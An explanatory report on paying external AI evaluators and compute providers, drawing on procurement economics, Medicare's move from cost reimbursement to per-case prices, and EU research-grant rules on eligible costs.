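# How to pay external AI evaluators and compute providers

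## What governments buy and the ways of paying for it

Governments and public bodies buy tests of AI models and time on the chips that run them. The tests come from external evaluators, organisations that examine models they did not develop. The chip time comes from compute providers, which can be cloud companies, universities or national supercomputing centres. The European Union pays for both. Its AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models, hires contractors for AI safety evaluations. Its planned AI gigafactories, which are very large computing centres, would earn a price per chip-hour under a cost cap.

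Public buyers have three basic ways to pay. Under cost reimbursement, the buyer repays what the provider records as spent on the work, sometimes with a fee on top. Under a unit price, the buyer pays a price agreed in advance for each unit delivered, such as one evaluation or one chip-hour (the use of one AI chip for one hour). Under a fixed price, the buyer pays one agreed sum for the whole job, whatever the job turns out to cost. Contracts often mix these methods. Which mix works depends a good deal on what the provider spends its money on, which is very different for evaluators and compute providers.

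### Tests of AI models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, is one example of an external evaluator. It measures what AI agents (models that act on a computer over many steps) can do, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. The buyer of such work gets a written judgement and the measurements that support it.

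Much of the cost is staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written on the Effective Altruism Forum that judging developers' arguments about safety means hiring people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, so METR competes with those companies for staff. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a page drawn from METR's tax filings, lists expenses of $8.2 million for 2024 and no income from selling services. Donations made up 99.7% of revenue. These figures show a government what METR spends, but not the going rate for its services.

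Labour is also a large part of the cost of smaller projects. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), a safety evaluation of how chatbots handle mental-health conversations, took about 125,000 model calls and 218 hours of human work, and the human work was the main cost. *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with human experts at experimental research, values chip time at $2.50 an hour and expert time at $119, so one hour of an expert's time costs as much as about 48 hours of chip time.

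The other big item is model usage. Developers charge for access to their models by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word, and an agent on a long task uses a great many tokens. These bills are hard to forecast. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose AI assistants, can cost $2,829 on a leading model, and costs for identical tasks varied 33-fold in one comparison of agent set-ups. A main cause was the choice of scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools. The evaluator chooses the scaffold, so it controls only part of the bill.

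*AutoformBench* (2026) tested nine models on translating advanced mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 3,069 runs that cost $125,606. The 1,369 failed runs took 61.8% of the money, or about $57 each, compared with about $28 for each successful run. The bill therefore depends on how well the model does, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

Tokens can cost more than labor in an automated benchmark and less in an evaluation that needs expert reviewers. In both cases, spending roughly follows the amount of work, and an evaluator between contracts has salaries to cover but few expensive idle machines.

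### Time on chips

Compute is short for computational power. In *Computing Commons*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) divide compute into hardware (mainly GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for AI), the software that manages the chips, and infrastructure such as servers, cabling and cooling. They sort public provision into four types: general-purpose supercomputers, facilities built for AI, networks of smaller centres, and vouchers or subsidies that users spend with commercial providers.

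Commercial providers sell by the hour, at prices that depend heavily on commitment. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) gives prices for an Amazon machine with eight AI chips. It costs $55.04 to $92.46 an hour on demand ($6.88 to $11.56 per chip) and $31.46 an hour if reserved in advance ($3.93 per chip). Spot capacity, which is spare machines that the seller can take back at any moment, can be discounted by close to 90%.

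The seller's costs help explain those gaps. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical US data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year. Its *The finances of AI* gives a capital cost (one-off spending on lasting assets) of $38 billion and an operating cost (electricity, staff, repairs and the like) of $0.9 billion a year. Servers account for 60% of the total. The owner has therefore committed roughly nine-tenths of the yearly cost before the first customer arrives.

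The yearly figure also depends on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Epoch AI's annual cost falls to about $7 billion if the computing equipment lasts seven years and rises to about $13 billion if it lasts three. A contract that refunds the provider's yearly costs therefore has to set an assumed lifetime, and whoever chooses it can change the bill by billions of dollars.

### Four meanings of cost

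A direct cost can be traced to a single piece of work, as with the staff hours and purchased tokens used to test one model. An indirect cost, or overhead, pays for something that many pieces of work share, such as the office, the security team or the payroll department. Full cost is the total of all direct and indirect costs, including wear on equipment. Marginal cost is the extra cost of supplying one more unit.

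The marginal cost of another evaluation is a large part of an evaluator's full cost, because someone has to do the work, whereas a compute provider's marginal cost is a small part of its full cost. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), a paper on how cloud contracts bill for AI models, includes a cost model of an eight-chip server. The server costs $285,000, plus 18% for networking and storage, spread over five years at 9.33% interest. With upkeep and data centre space, the total is about $119,000 a year, or $1.70 per chip-hour, whether the chips are busy or idle. Electricity is extra. At the paper's $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a server drawing its full 10.2 kilowatts uses about $0.19 of power per chip-hour. One more hour on an idle chip therefore costs the owner at most about 20 cents, roughly a tenth of the full cost.

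An owner who charged the marginal cost would never recover the $119,000. This is a standard problem in the economics of railways and water mains. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work of that year's Nobel laureate in economics, explains that a firm with large fixed costs runs at a loss if it prices at marginal cost, and that public funds then have to cover the loss.

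The full cost per hour depends on how many hours customers use. Take a centre with 1,000 chips that costs €20 million a year to own and run. It can offer 8.76 million chip-hours a year. If customers use 90% of those hours (7.88 million), each one costs about €2.54. If they use 50% (4.38 million), each costs €4.57. The chips, staff and building cost the same in both cases, and the calculation ignores a small fall in electricity use at 50%. The server model in *Who Pays for Thinking?* shows the same pattern, with a cost per busy chip-hour of $1.90 at 90% use, $2.40 at 70% and $3.40 at 50%. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) has a much cheaper chip, at $0.78 an hour in constant use, but $0.64 of that is still the purchase price spread over three years.

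The provider, the government or both must bear the risk that chips sit idle. If the centre sells at €3 per unit, it earns about €3.7 million over its costs at 90% use, breaks even at 76% and loses about €6.9 million at 50%. Under full cost reimbursement, the government would cover the idle hours instead. A guaranteed purchase, in which a buyer promises to take a set amount before the service exists, splits the risk. It also reassures a firm that must buy chips before it is paid. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how a payer may be tempted to cut the payment once a firm has sunk its money. A firm that expects this may never build.

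### One formula for payment

Most of these arrangements fit one line:

payment = F + s × C

Here C is the cost that the provider records, F is a fixed sum, and s is the share of recorded cost that the buyer reimburses, between 0 and 1. The provider's profit is the payment minus C, which equals F − (1 − s) × C. The provider therefore keeps a share 1 − s of every euro it saves and bears the same share of every extra euro it spends.

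The table shows the provider's profit under three contracts for a job that both sides expect to cost €10 million, both when that forecast is right and when it is wrong. If it is right, each contract would give the provider a profit of €0.5 million.

| Contract | Cost is €9m | Cost is €10m | Cost is €12m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost reimbursement plus fee (s = 1, F = €0.5m) | €0.5m | €0.5m | €0.5m |
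| Fixed price (s = 0, F = €10.5m) | €1.5m | €0.5m | −€1.5m |
| Half-share (s = 0.5, F = €5.5m) | €1.0m | €0.5m | −€0.5m |

If the work costs €12 million, the buyer pays €12.5 million under cost reimbursement, €10.5 million under the fixed price and €11.5 million under the half-share contract. A unit price sets s to zero and F to the price times the number of units, so the provider earns more by delivering more.

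If the cost reimbursement contract has a ceiling of €11 million, nothing changes when costs are €9 million or €10 million, but the provider loses €1 million when they are €12 million. The provider pays for overruns above the ceiling and still gains nothing from savings, which is rather unattractive unless the fee is generous.

The formula does not specify which expenses belong in C. A provider with several customers can assign shared costs to the contract that reimburses them, and it gains more from doing so when s is larger.

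### Effort against excess profit

The fixed price in the table gives the provider every reason to economise, but that alone does not make it the best choice. Laffont and Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986) explains why. In its model, the buyer sees the final cost but not how cheaply the provider is able to work or how hard its managers tried to save, which together determine that cost. Managers keep a share 1 − s of each euro saved, and they put in effort only while the next saved euro is worth the trouble to them. With s = 1 they keep nothing and make no effort, while with s = 0 they keep the whole euro and make as much effort as is worth making.

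A fixed price can make the government overpay. Suppose only one evaluator can do a job, and only the evaluator knows whether it will cost €8 million or €12 million. The fixed price must be €12 million to ensure that the evaluator accepts, which gives it a €4 million profit if its cost is €8 million. Plain cost reimbursement removes that profit, but also any reason to save. A half-share contract with F = €6 million, which pays F plus half the cost, is a compromise. The evaluator breaks even if its cost is €12 million and makes €2 million if its cost is €8 million.

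Laffont and Tirole propose offering evaluators a choice, in this case between the half-share contract and a fixed price of €10 million. The expensive evaluator would lose €2 million on the fixed price, so it takes the half-share. The cheap one would earn €2 million under either contract at its current cost, but it picks the fixed price because it would then keep all of any further saving. The government pays no more than before and gets full effort from the cheap provider. The complete model has a menu of such contracts, and only the most efficient provider ends up with a pure fixed price. The government accepts some slack from the others to keep windfalls down, so a high bill does not prove that a contract was badly designed.

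To offer a full menu of contracts, the buyer must know the range of possible costs, which is difficult. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports a simpler result by the economist William Rogerson. Under particular assumptions about how costs and effort behave, a menu of just two contracts, one cost reimbursement and one fixed price, captures at least three-quarters of the gain from a full menu. Better information about costs, such as from competing bids or a comparison with similar firms, also strengthens the case for a fixed price. Buyers can compare chip time against a visible market, but mostly can't do so for evaluations.

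### Work that changes on the way

Laffont and Tirole assume that both sides can specify the job at the outset. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, dropped that assumption with building contracts in mind. Plans may fail on site, the ground may differ from the survey, or the owner may want something else. Under a fixed price, the contractor owes only what the contract describes, so every change must be renegotiated with a contractor already on the job. Under cost reimbursement, the contractor does the extra work and adds it to the bill.

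The buyer has to weigh the savings from a fixed price against the expected cost of a change midway. Suppose a fixed price would save €1 million through better cost control, but a change would cost €4 million in haggling and delay that cost reimbursement would avoid. Cost reimbursement is then the better choice if the chance of a change is above one in four. The buyer can lower that chance by writing a fuller specification, and will do so for a simple job because it is cheap. For a complex job, each further contingency costs more to foresee and describe, so the buyer stops sooner, leaves more gaps, and does better with cost reimbursement.

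In *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003) studied private building contracts in Northern California, where buyers negotiated 44% of non-residential projects and put 18% out to open bidding. Complex projects were more likely to be negotiated, and negotiation usually goes together with cost reimbursement. This fits the theory, but supports it only to the extent that private buyers choose well. Public bodies in the same region used competitive bidding for 97% of their building projects, which Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis suspect is wasteful for the complex ones. Even contracts for simple work are incomplete. For highway paving, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimate in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that the costs of adapting the contract average about 10% of the winning bid.

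An evaluation of a new AI model is much like the complicated building. Between signing and delivery, the developer may release a different version, or the tests may prove too easy and need replacing. A chip-hour is closer to paving, because it is easier to specify in advance.

### Quality that nobody measures

Both theories so far assume that the buyer can recognise a finished job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) covers jobs that the buyer can only partly measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, a worker divides limited attention between tasks, so raising the reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the less pay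 should depend on results in the measurable one. In some cases the best contract is a flat wage that ignores measured results, even when the measurements are good.

(A flat wage is easy to confuse with a fixed price, and in this respect they are near opposites. The wage-earner gains nothing by cutting corners. The fixed-price contractor keeps every euro that a cut corner saves.)

In a procurement contract, cost is easier to measure than quality. An evaluator on a fixed price can save money by using fewer experts, repeating each test fewer times, or stopping the model early, and its report may look much the same. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that longer tasks need larger token budgets, so a capped budget cuts off the longest tasks first and can understate what a model is able to do. The *AutoformBench* figures show that long, failing runs are also the expensive ones, so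 the cuts that save the most money are the ones most likely to leave a dangerous ability unnoticed.

Chip time has a milder version of the problem. Sochat and Milroy report that machines advertised as the same type can contain different generations of hardware, and in one of their studies a cloud provider charged $4,000 for machines that sat idle waiting for the rest of the order, which never arrived. A provider paid by the hour earns more by billing more hours, so the contract has to define what counts as a delivered hour.

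According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, quality is a reason for weak incentives to cut costs only when buyers cannot judge it before they purchase. When they can, good quality attracts more customers, so the payer can reward sales instead. Researchers choosing between computing centres can judge some of the quality in advance, but a government commissioning a single evaluation mostly cannot.

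Holmstrom and Milgrom propose giving the measurable work to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. An evaluation contract could similarly set a unit price for each run of a standard test and reimburse hours spent on open-ended investigation. But a firm that does both has a reason to record hours spent on standard tests as investigation.

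## US Medicare's move from reported costs to a price per case

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older people. Until October 1983, it paid hospitals a share of the costs they reported. It then began to pay a set price for each hospital stay, based on the patient's diagnosis. This is probably the best-measured large switch from cost reimbursement to a unit price, because hospitals keep records of how long patients stay, what staff and equipment they use, and who dies.

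### Payment on reported costs

Under the old rules, Medicare reimbursed a share of each hospital's inpatient labour and capital expenses equal to Medicare patients' share of its inpatient days (Acemoglu and Finkelstein, 2008, *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries*). If that share was 40%, a hospital that hired another nurse for $50,000 a year got $20,000 of it back from Medicare, and one that employed one nurse fewer received $20,000 less. In the formula payment = F + s × C, s was 1 for Medicare's share of the costs.

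Hospital spending had been rising faster than the economy for several decades, and the reform was an attempt to slow it.

### A price for each diagnosis

The new system sorts every stay into a diagnosis-related group, mainly by the patient's main illness, any other illnesses or complications, and any surgery. Each group has a weight that reflects how costly its patients are compared with patients in general. The core of the formula is

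price per case = group weight × base rate

Medicare's base rates for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026 were $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital costs, or $7,277 together. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives them in *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2025). The table applies these rates to heart failure, using the group weights that the Kentucky Cabinet for Health and Family Services lists for the same year.

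| Heart failure patient | Group weight | Price per case |
|---|---|---|
| With a major complication or second illness | 1.2838 | $9,342 |
| With a lesser one | 0.8490 | $6,178 |
| With neither | 0.5660 | $4,119 |

A hospital that treats the first patient for $8,000 keeps $1,342, and one that spends $11,000 loses $1,658. Medicare adjusts these base prices for local wages and pays extra to hospitals that train doctors or treat many poor patients.

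Medicare still bases part of its payment on cost for the most expensive patients. If a stay costs more than the price plus a fixed loss ($40,397 in 2026), Medicare pays 80% of the excess. Suppose the first heart failure patient costs $70,000. The threshold is $49,739, so the hospital gets 80% of the remaining $20,261, or $16,209, on top of the $9,342 price. It still loses about $44,000. Medicare funds these extra payments by lowering the base rate for everyone.

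Medicare also still uses reported costs to set the weights. IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the Illinois hospital association, explains that the weights in force since October 2026 are based on a recent year of hospital bills and the hospitals' 2024 cost reports. But each weight is a national figure, so a hospital that cuts its own costs barely changes its own price. In the theory, this kind of comparison with similar firms strengthens the case for fixed prices.

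The payer still has to set the price level every year. The general increase for fiscal 2027 is 2.3%, which is a 3.2% rise in the prices of what hospitals buy minus 0.9 points for expected productivity growth. After other corrections, the operating rate rose by only 1.43%, and the fixed loss rose by 22%, to $49,346. A year and a half earlier, MedPAC's commissioners had voted 15 to 2 to recommend that Congress raise the 2026 rates by one point more than the law provided (*Hospital inpatient and outpatient services*, 2025).

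### Shorter stays and the quality of care

A price per case gives hospitals a reason to send patients home sooner, and they did. Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, compared Medicare patients from 1981–82 with others from 1985–86. The 14,012 patients had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a hip fracture or a stroke. The average stay fell by 24% between the two periods.

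After the reform, the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 16.1% to 12.6%, but this overstates the improvement because patients who leave earlier are more likely to die elsewhere. Deaths within a fixed period after admission are a fairer measure. Adjusted for how sick patients were on arrival, deaths within 30 days were 1.1% lower than before, and deaths within 180 days hardly changed (29.6% before, 29.0% after). Among patients admitted from home, 4% more did not go straight back there.

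The same research programme, run jointly by the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles, did find one clear harm. *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Draper, Rogers and colleagues, 2006) summarises the full study of 16,758 patients at 300 hospitals. The share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22%, which implies a rise from about 14% to 17%. Of the unstable patients, 16% died within 90 days, compared with 10% of the stable ones. Some of that gap must reflect how ill the unstable patients were anyway, but they were not ready to leave. The number who went home unstable rose by 43%, and part of the work of their recovery moved from hospitals to families and no longer appeared in anyone's accounts.

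The RAND team had no control group, because the whole country switched at about the same time, and hospital care had already been improving before 1983. Rogers, Draper and colleagues (1990), in *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment System*, used trends over time to separate the reform's effect from the existing improvement. They concluded that the reform had no effect on deaths after hospital treatment and that care in hospital went on improving as before, but that the reform increased the chance that patients went home in unstable condition. The falling death rates are not evidence that the new prices helped, and the general improvement could have hidden a small harm.

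*The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payments*, by the economist David Cutler, compares hospitals that gained from the new prices with hospitals that lost. Where a hospital's average price fell, more patients died in hospital or soon after discharge, but the difference had disappeared one or two years later. Some patients seem to have died sooner than they would have otherwise. Readmissions also rose, which Cutler attributes to the loss of payment for each extra treatment. Draper and colleagues found no change in readmissions for the five conditions they studied, so the evidence on readmissions is mixed.

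Acemoglu and Finkelstein's review of earlier research reports declines in hospital spending, length of stay and admissions, without substantial harm to health. Most of that research only compared the years before and after the change. The fall in admissions is a bit surprising, because a hospital paid per case has a reason to admit more people.

### Capital stayed on the old rules

The 1983 price covered only operating costs. Medicare kept reimbursing hospitals for their reported capital costs, mainly depreciation and interest, apparently because a price for capital was harder to design. The law exempted capital from the price for three years, and a series of last-minute delays extended the exemption to October 1991. A ten-year transition followed, so the price did not fully cover capital until 2001.

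Acemoglu and Finkelstein noticed that the reform should make staff more expensive relative to machines, because Medicare paid a fixed price per case for operating costs but kept reimbursing capital costs. Most others who studied the reform treated it as a plain switch to fixed prices and expected hospitals to cut back on expensive technology.

Suppose Medicare patients account for 40% of a hospital's days, and a machine would cost $100,000 a year and save $80,000 a year in nursing. Under the old rules, Medicare covered 40% of the cost of both machines and nursing, so the machine would cost the hospital $60,000 and save it $48,000, and the hospital would not buy it. After 1983, Medicare still covered 40% of the machine, but its price per case stayed the same however little the hospital spent on nurses. The hospital would still pay $60,000 but would keep the full $80,000, a gain of $20,000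 a year. Medicare would pay $40,000 more for capital. The change was meant to save money, but it made the purchase profitable for the hospital while raising the total cost of the same care by $20,000.

In the payment formula, C had shrunk to one category of spending, with s still at 1 for that category and at 0 for everything else. Any provider that can replace other spending with spending in that category has a reason to do it.

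To test this, Acemoglu and Finkelstein used yearly survey data on about 6,200 hospitals from 1980 to 1986. Unlike the RAND team, they could compare hospitals with different shares of Medicare patients. The reform changed only Medicare's payments, so it should have affected hospitals with many Medicare patients more than those with few. If the two groups followed parallel trends before the reform and diverged afterwards, the reform is the likely cause. They measured the mix of capital and labour by depreciation's share of operating expenses, which averaged 4.5%.

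This ratio rose by about 0.42 points at a hospital with an average Medicare share (38%), an increase of roughly 10% over three years. Almost all of the increase came from the denominator, operating expenses, which fell by about 2.6% a year relative to a hospital without Medicare patients. Depreciation did not change detectably. The average hospital also added about one more type of facility to the 25 it already had. Since total capital spending was flat, hospitals probably spent less on other capital, such as buildings. Of ten advanced technologies the study tracked individually, three spread significantly faster even after a strict correction for multiple tests: open-heart surgery, CT scanners and neonatal intensive care.

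Shorter stays are one way equipment could replace labour, because each day in a hospital bed uses a lot of nursing and more intensive treatment at the start can cut the number of days. Stays shortened more in hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients, but even for a hospital with only Medicare patients, the estimate implies a fall of about 9% over three years, against 24% in the RAND sample. The samples differ, since RAND covered patients with five severe conditions and the later study averaged over all hospital patients, but the gap suggests that a good part of the 24% had other causes.

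Two other explanations are possible but fit the evidence less well. Depreciation reflects past purchases, so the ratio could have risen for a while just because hospitals were shrinking. That effect should have faded, but it grew each year. Hospitals might also have been building up capital in the hope of a better rate once Medicare began to set a price for it. If so, they would probably have borrowed more as well, since Medicare also reimbursed interest, but they did not.

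A more worrying problem is that some of the comparison hospitals, such as psychiatric and children's hospitals, were exempt from the reform and may have followed different trends. When Acemoglu and Finkelstein compare only hospitals of the same type, the effect on the capital-labour ratio shrinks to about a third of its size and is only borderline significant. The effect on the number of facilities hardly changes. The evidence that hospitals adopted more technology is therefore firmer than the evidence for a 10% rise in the capital-labour ratio.

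The result for neonatal intensive care is odd, because Medicare patients are not newborns. One explanation in the paper is that the rules gave hospitals considerable freedom in choosing which costs to assign to Medicare. If so, a government programme for the elderly helped to pay for equipment for babies without anyone having decided that it should.

### Moving patients into better-paid groups

A price per case depends on the patient's group, which the hospital's own records determine. In the heart failure table, recording the second illness as major instead of lesser adds $3,164, or 51%, to the price, even if the treatment is the same.

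Dafny (2005) measured this in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, using a 1988 change in Medicare's prices. As NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* explains, about 40% of the groups came in pairs. The better-paid group in each pair covered patients who were at least 70 or had complications, and the other covered younger patients without complications. Analysts found that age made little difference to the cost of uncomplicated cases, so Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices. Prices rose 11% on average for the better-paid groups and fell 6% for the others. Only patients with complications now qualified for the better-paid group, and hospitals gained more than before from recording a complication. Costs had not changed, so any response by hospitals was a response to price.

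Dafny examined a 20% sample of Medicare hospital stays from 1985 to 1991. Hospitals responded mainly by recording more patients in the groups whose prices had risen most, a practice called upcoding, and for-profit hospitals did this most. Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or gave those patients more or better care, so Medicare paid more for about the same treatment.

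Some upcoding is fraud, and some may just be more careful record-keeping, which also raises the hospital's payment. The problem persists, and Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue* reports more recent research suggesting that public and private payers spend billions of dollars more a year than historical rates would predict.

Medicare keeps revising its definition of a case and the rules for paying for one. The number of groups it sorts cases into went from 772 to 768 in October 2026, after 14 additions and 18 deletions, according to *Healthcare Reimbursement*, a comparison by HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers. MedPAC's guide describes several rules that adjust the price. A hospital that moves a patient to another hospital well before the usual length of stay gets a daily rate instead of the full price, and for some groups the same rule applies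 to patients who go on to a nursing facility. Hospitals with too many readmissions can lose up to 3% of their base payments. Another 2% depends on measures such as outcomes and patients' experience, and the quarter of hospitals with the most preventable harm, such as falls and infections, generally lose 1%. Most of these rules address problems that a plain price per case encourages.

### What carries over to AI testing and chip time

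If a government set prices for evaluations by difficulty, it would have to define the difficulty groups, as Medicare does, and the evaluator would usually know best which group a job belonged in. Dafny's result suggests that the share of evaluations labeled "complex" would grow. The government could reduce the problem by assigning the group itself before the work starts, though it would sometimes get it wrong. Chip time needs weights too, since an hour on a new chip does much more work than an hour on an old one. A provider would gain from any weight that overrates the chips it owns.

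The split between capital and operating costs carries over to AI contracts as well. If a contract reimburses an evaluator's tokens at cost but covers staff with a fixed fee, the evaluator bears the cost of experts but not of tokens. Like the hospitals, it then has a reason to substitute, by doing more automated runs and giving experts less time to read the transcripts. A computing centre that is reimbursed for chips but must pay for user support out of an hourly price has a similar reason to buy too many chips and hire too few people. Capital also matters more here, since it makes up roughly nine-tenths of the yearly cost of a large data centre, while depreciation was only about 4.5% of a hospital's operating expenses. If a contract reimbursed capital and set a price for the rest, the price would limit only a small part of the spending.

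AI evaluation lacks Medicare's large number of similar cases. About 3,150 hospitals are paid under the price system, which accounted for $109 billion of spending in fiscal 2023. Suppose the cost of a single case typically differs from the price by $10,000 in either direction. The average gap would then be about $300 per case for a hospital with 1,000 such cases, but about $5,000 per contract for an evaluator with four contracts. That could ruin the evaluator if the price is also around $10,000. The small number of providers would also weaken the incentive to cut costs. If one evaluator did half the jobs in a group, its own reported costs would make up half of the average that set its next price.

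Medicare makes exceptions for hospitals in this position. It still reimburses about 1,350 small rural hospitals for their reasonable costs, and it pays some others with very few patients up to 25% on top of the price per case. Most AI evaluators look more like these hospitals than like a large urban one.

Buyers of AI evaluations also have nothing like the hospitals' outcome data. The RAND team could check whether patients were alive after 180 days. An evaluator that stops testing too early may miss a dangerous ability, and there is no date by which the buyer would find out.

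## EU research grants and the definition of an eligible cost

The European Union still funds much of its research by reimbursing reported costs, as Medicare did for most hospitals until 1983. Many European evaluators and computing centres depend partly on this money, most of which comes from two programmes. Horizon Europe funds research from 2021 to 2027, as Horizon 2020 did in the seven years before, and Digital Europe pays for putting technology such as supercomputers and AI facilities into use. A typical grant repays all or part of the provider's eligible costs (the ones the rules allow it to count), up to a maximum fixed in the grant.

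The European Commission's *Annotated Grant Agreement* (2025) is the official commentary on the standard contract, and much of it explains which costs are eligible. An actual cost has to be necessary for the project, fall within the project's dates and be traceable in the provider's accounts. The Commission rejects any ineligible costs that a provider declares, according to *General Eligibility of Costs (Article 6.1)*, a copy of the rule published by the software company EMDESK. These may still be real expenses, which then have to be paid from other funds.

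### Adding up a grant on actual costs

For a normal Horizon Europe research project, the sum is

eligible cost = 1.25 × (staff days × daily rate + depreciation + purchases) + subcontracts

The daily rate is an employee's annual cost, including the employer's social contributions, divided by 215 working days. An employee who costs €86,000 a year has a daily rate of €400. Staff sign monthly declarations of the days they spend on the project, and nobody can declare more than 215 days a year. An employer that pays more for project work can claim the higher rate only up to what it would pay for similar work on a nationally funded project. An evaluator therefore can't use an EU grant to match AI companies' salaries unless it already pays that much.

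The eligible cost of equipment is normally its depreciation, not its purchase price, and only the part that matches the project's length and its actual use of the machine. Purchases include travel and the tokens an evaluator buys to run a model. The grant adds a flat 25% for overhead, except on subcontracts, where another organisation carries out part of the project itself.

Suppose an evaluation centre runs a two-year project that uses 600 staff days at €400 each and €62,000 of tokens and travel. The project also uses the centre's own server, which cost €300,000 and should last five years. The project takes 40% of the server's hours, other users take another 40%, and the server is idle for the remaining 20%. Depreciation over the two years is €120,000, and the project can claim 40% of that, or €48,000. But the project accounts for half of the hours used, so its share of the real cost is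 €60,000. The centre also pays interest on the loan for the server, and its real overhead for the project is €150,000.

| Item | Full cost | Eligible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| Server depreciation | €60,000 | €48,000 |
| Interest on the server loan | €15,000 | €0 |
| Tokens and travel | €62,000 | €62,000 |
| Overhead | €150,000 | €87,500 |
| Total | €527,000 | €437,500 |

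Horizon Europe repays 100% of eligible costs for research projects, so the centre receives €437,500 and has to cover the remaining €89,500, which is 17% of the full cost. A university can often do this from its national funding. A young nonprofit evaluator has to ask donors for the money or charge its other customers more.

The gap is wider in programmes that repay only part of the eligible cost. Digital Europe's flat rate for overhead is 7%, and many of its grants pay half of the eligible cost, which would give this centre €187,250. National governments often pay the other half, but they tend to calculate it from the same eligible cost, so the overhead above 7% is still unfunded.

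Interest matters more for chips than for most research equipment. Repaying a five-year loan for the eight-chip server in *Who Pays for Thinking?* would cost roughly $87,000 a year, while depreciation alone is about $67,000. A centre that borrowed to buy the server could not claim the $20,000 difference, which is interest.

The flat rate can also overpay. If the centre's real overhead were €60,000, it would almost exactly break even on this project, despite losing money on the server. Nobody has to report the real figure, so the Commission doesn't learn from the claim which kind of centre it is paying. (US universities negotiate individual overhead rates with their government, which at least requires them to work out the number.)

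In the payment formula from the first section, s is 1.25 here for direct costs other than subcontracting, and 0 for overhead. Every extra euro of these direct costs brings in €1.25 until the grant reaches its maximum. A centre therefore gains by recording a systems administrator's time as project days instead of overhead, which may be correct if the administrator worked on the project. It also gains more from doing a test itself than from paying a specialist firm, because €100,000 of testing brings in €125,000 in-house and €100,000 as a subcontract. However, in-house work also has overhead costs, such as office space and payroll.

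A newer option lets a Horizon Europe grant holder use one average daily rate for its whole workforce instead of calculating a rate for each person. An organisation with 40 full-time employees who together cost €2.58 million a year would have an average rate of €300 a day. The evaluators in the example cost €400 a day, so the organisation would claim €100 less in direct costs than it spends on each day they work, and €100 more than it spends on each day worked by a junior employee who costs €200. The average rate requires much less paperwork, but the claim no longer shows what the people who did the work were paid. It also gives organisations a reason to put their cheaper staff on EU projects, which is awkward when expert judgement is scarce.

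### Chips that a centre supplies to its own project

A university's computing centre often supplies chip time to the university's own projects. There is no outside seller, so there is no market invoice. The centre charges the project a unit cost per chip-hour, which it works out from its own accounts. This is called internal invoicing. The unit cost can't include a profit, or any expense that the project already claims under another heading.

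Horizon 2020 excluded overhead from the unit cost and added the 25% flat rate to it. Horizon Europe removed the flat rate for these charges but lets the centre include its actual indirect costs, according to UKRO's *Clarification on Charging Actual Indirect Costs as Part of Internally Invoiced Goods*. UKRO is the Brussels office that advises British research organisations on EU funding. The table shows what a centre could claim for one chip-hour with €2.00 of direct costs.

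| Real overhead per chip-hour | Horizon 2020 claim | Horizon Europe claim |
|---|---|---|
| €0.20 | €2.50 | €2.20 |
| €0.50 | €2.50 | €2.50 |
| €0.80 | €2.50 | €2.80 |

A project that uses 50,000 chip-hours gets €15,000 more than before if the centre's real overhead is €0.80 per chip-hour, and €15,000 less if it is €0.20. The new rule is closer to full cost, but the centre needs accounts that show which part of the university's administration, buildings and security serves the chips. Without them, a centre may claim only €2.00 per chip-hour, even if its overhead is high.

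Horizon 2020 paid a centre 25% for the overhead on its chips regardless of the actual amount, so the centre had no reason to measure it. Horizon Europe gives centres a reason to measure that overhead, and to do so generously by moving shared costs into the expenses charged through chip-hours. The Commission revised its guidance on those expenses in April 2025.

UKRO reports that several of its subscribers asked whether they could declare 25% to be their usual accounting practice and include it in the unit cost. This would have reproduced the Horizon 2020 result. But the rule requires actual indirect costs, and a percentage that isn't derived from the accounts is hard to describe as an actual cost.

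The unit cost also depends on which hours the centre divides by, and most of the argument about who pays for unused capacity is about this choice. At 90% use, the 1,000-chip centre in the first section costs €2.54 per chip-hour if it divides its costs by the hours people used, so its projects pay for the idle chips. If it divides by all the hours it could have supplied, the cost is €2.28 and the centre pays for the idle chips itself.

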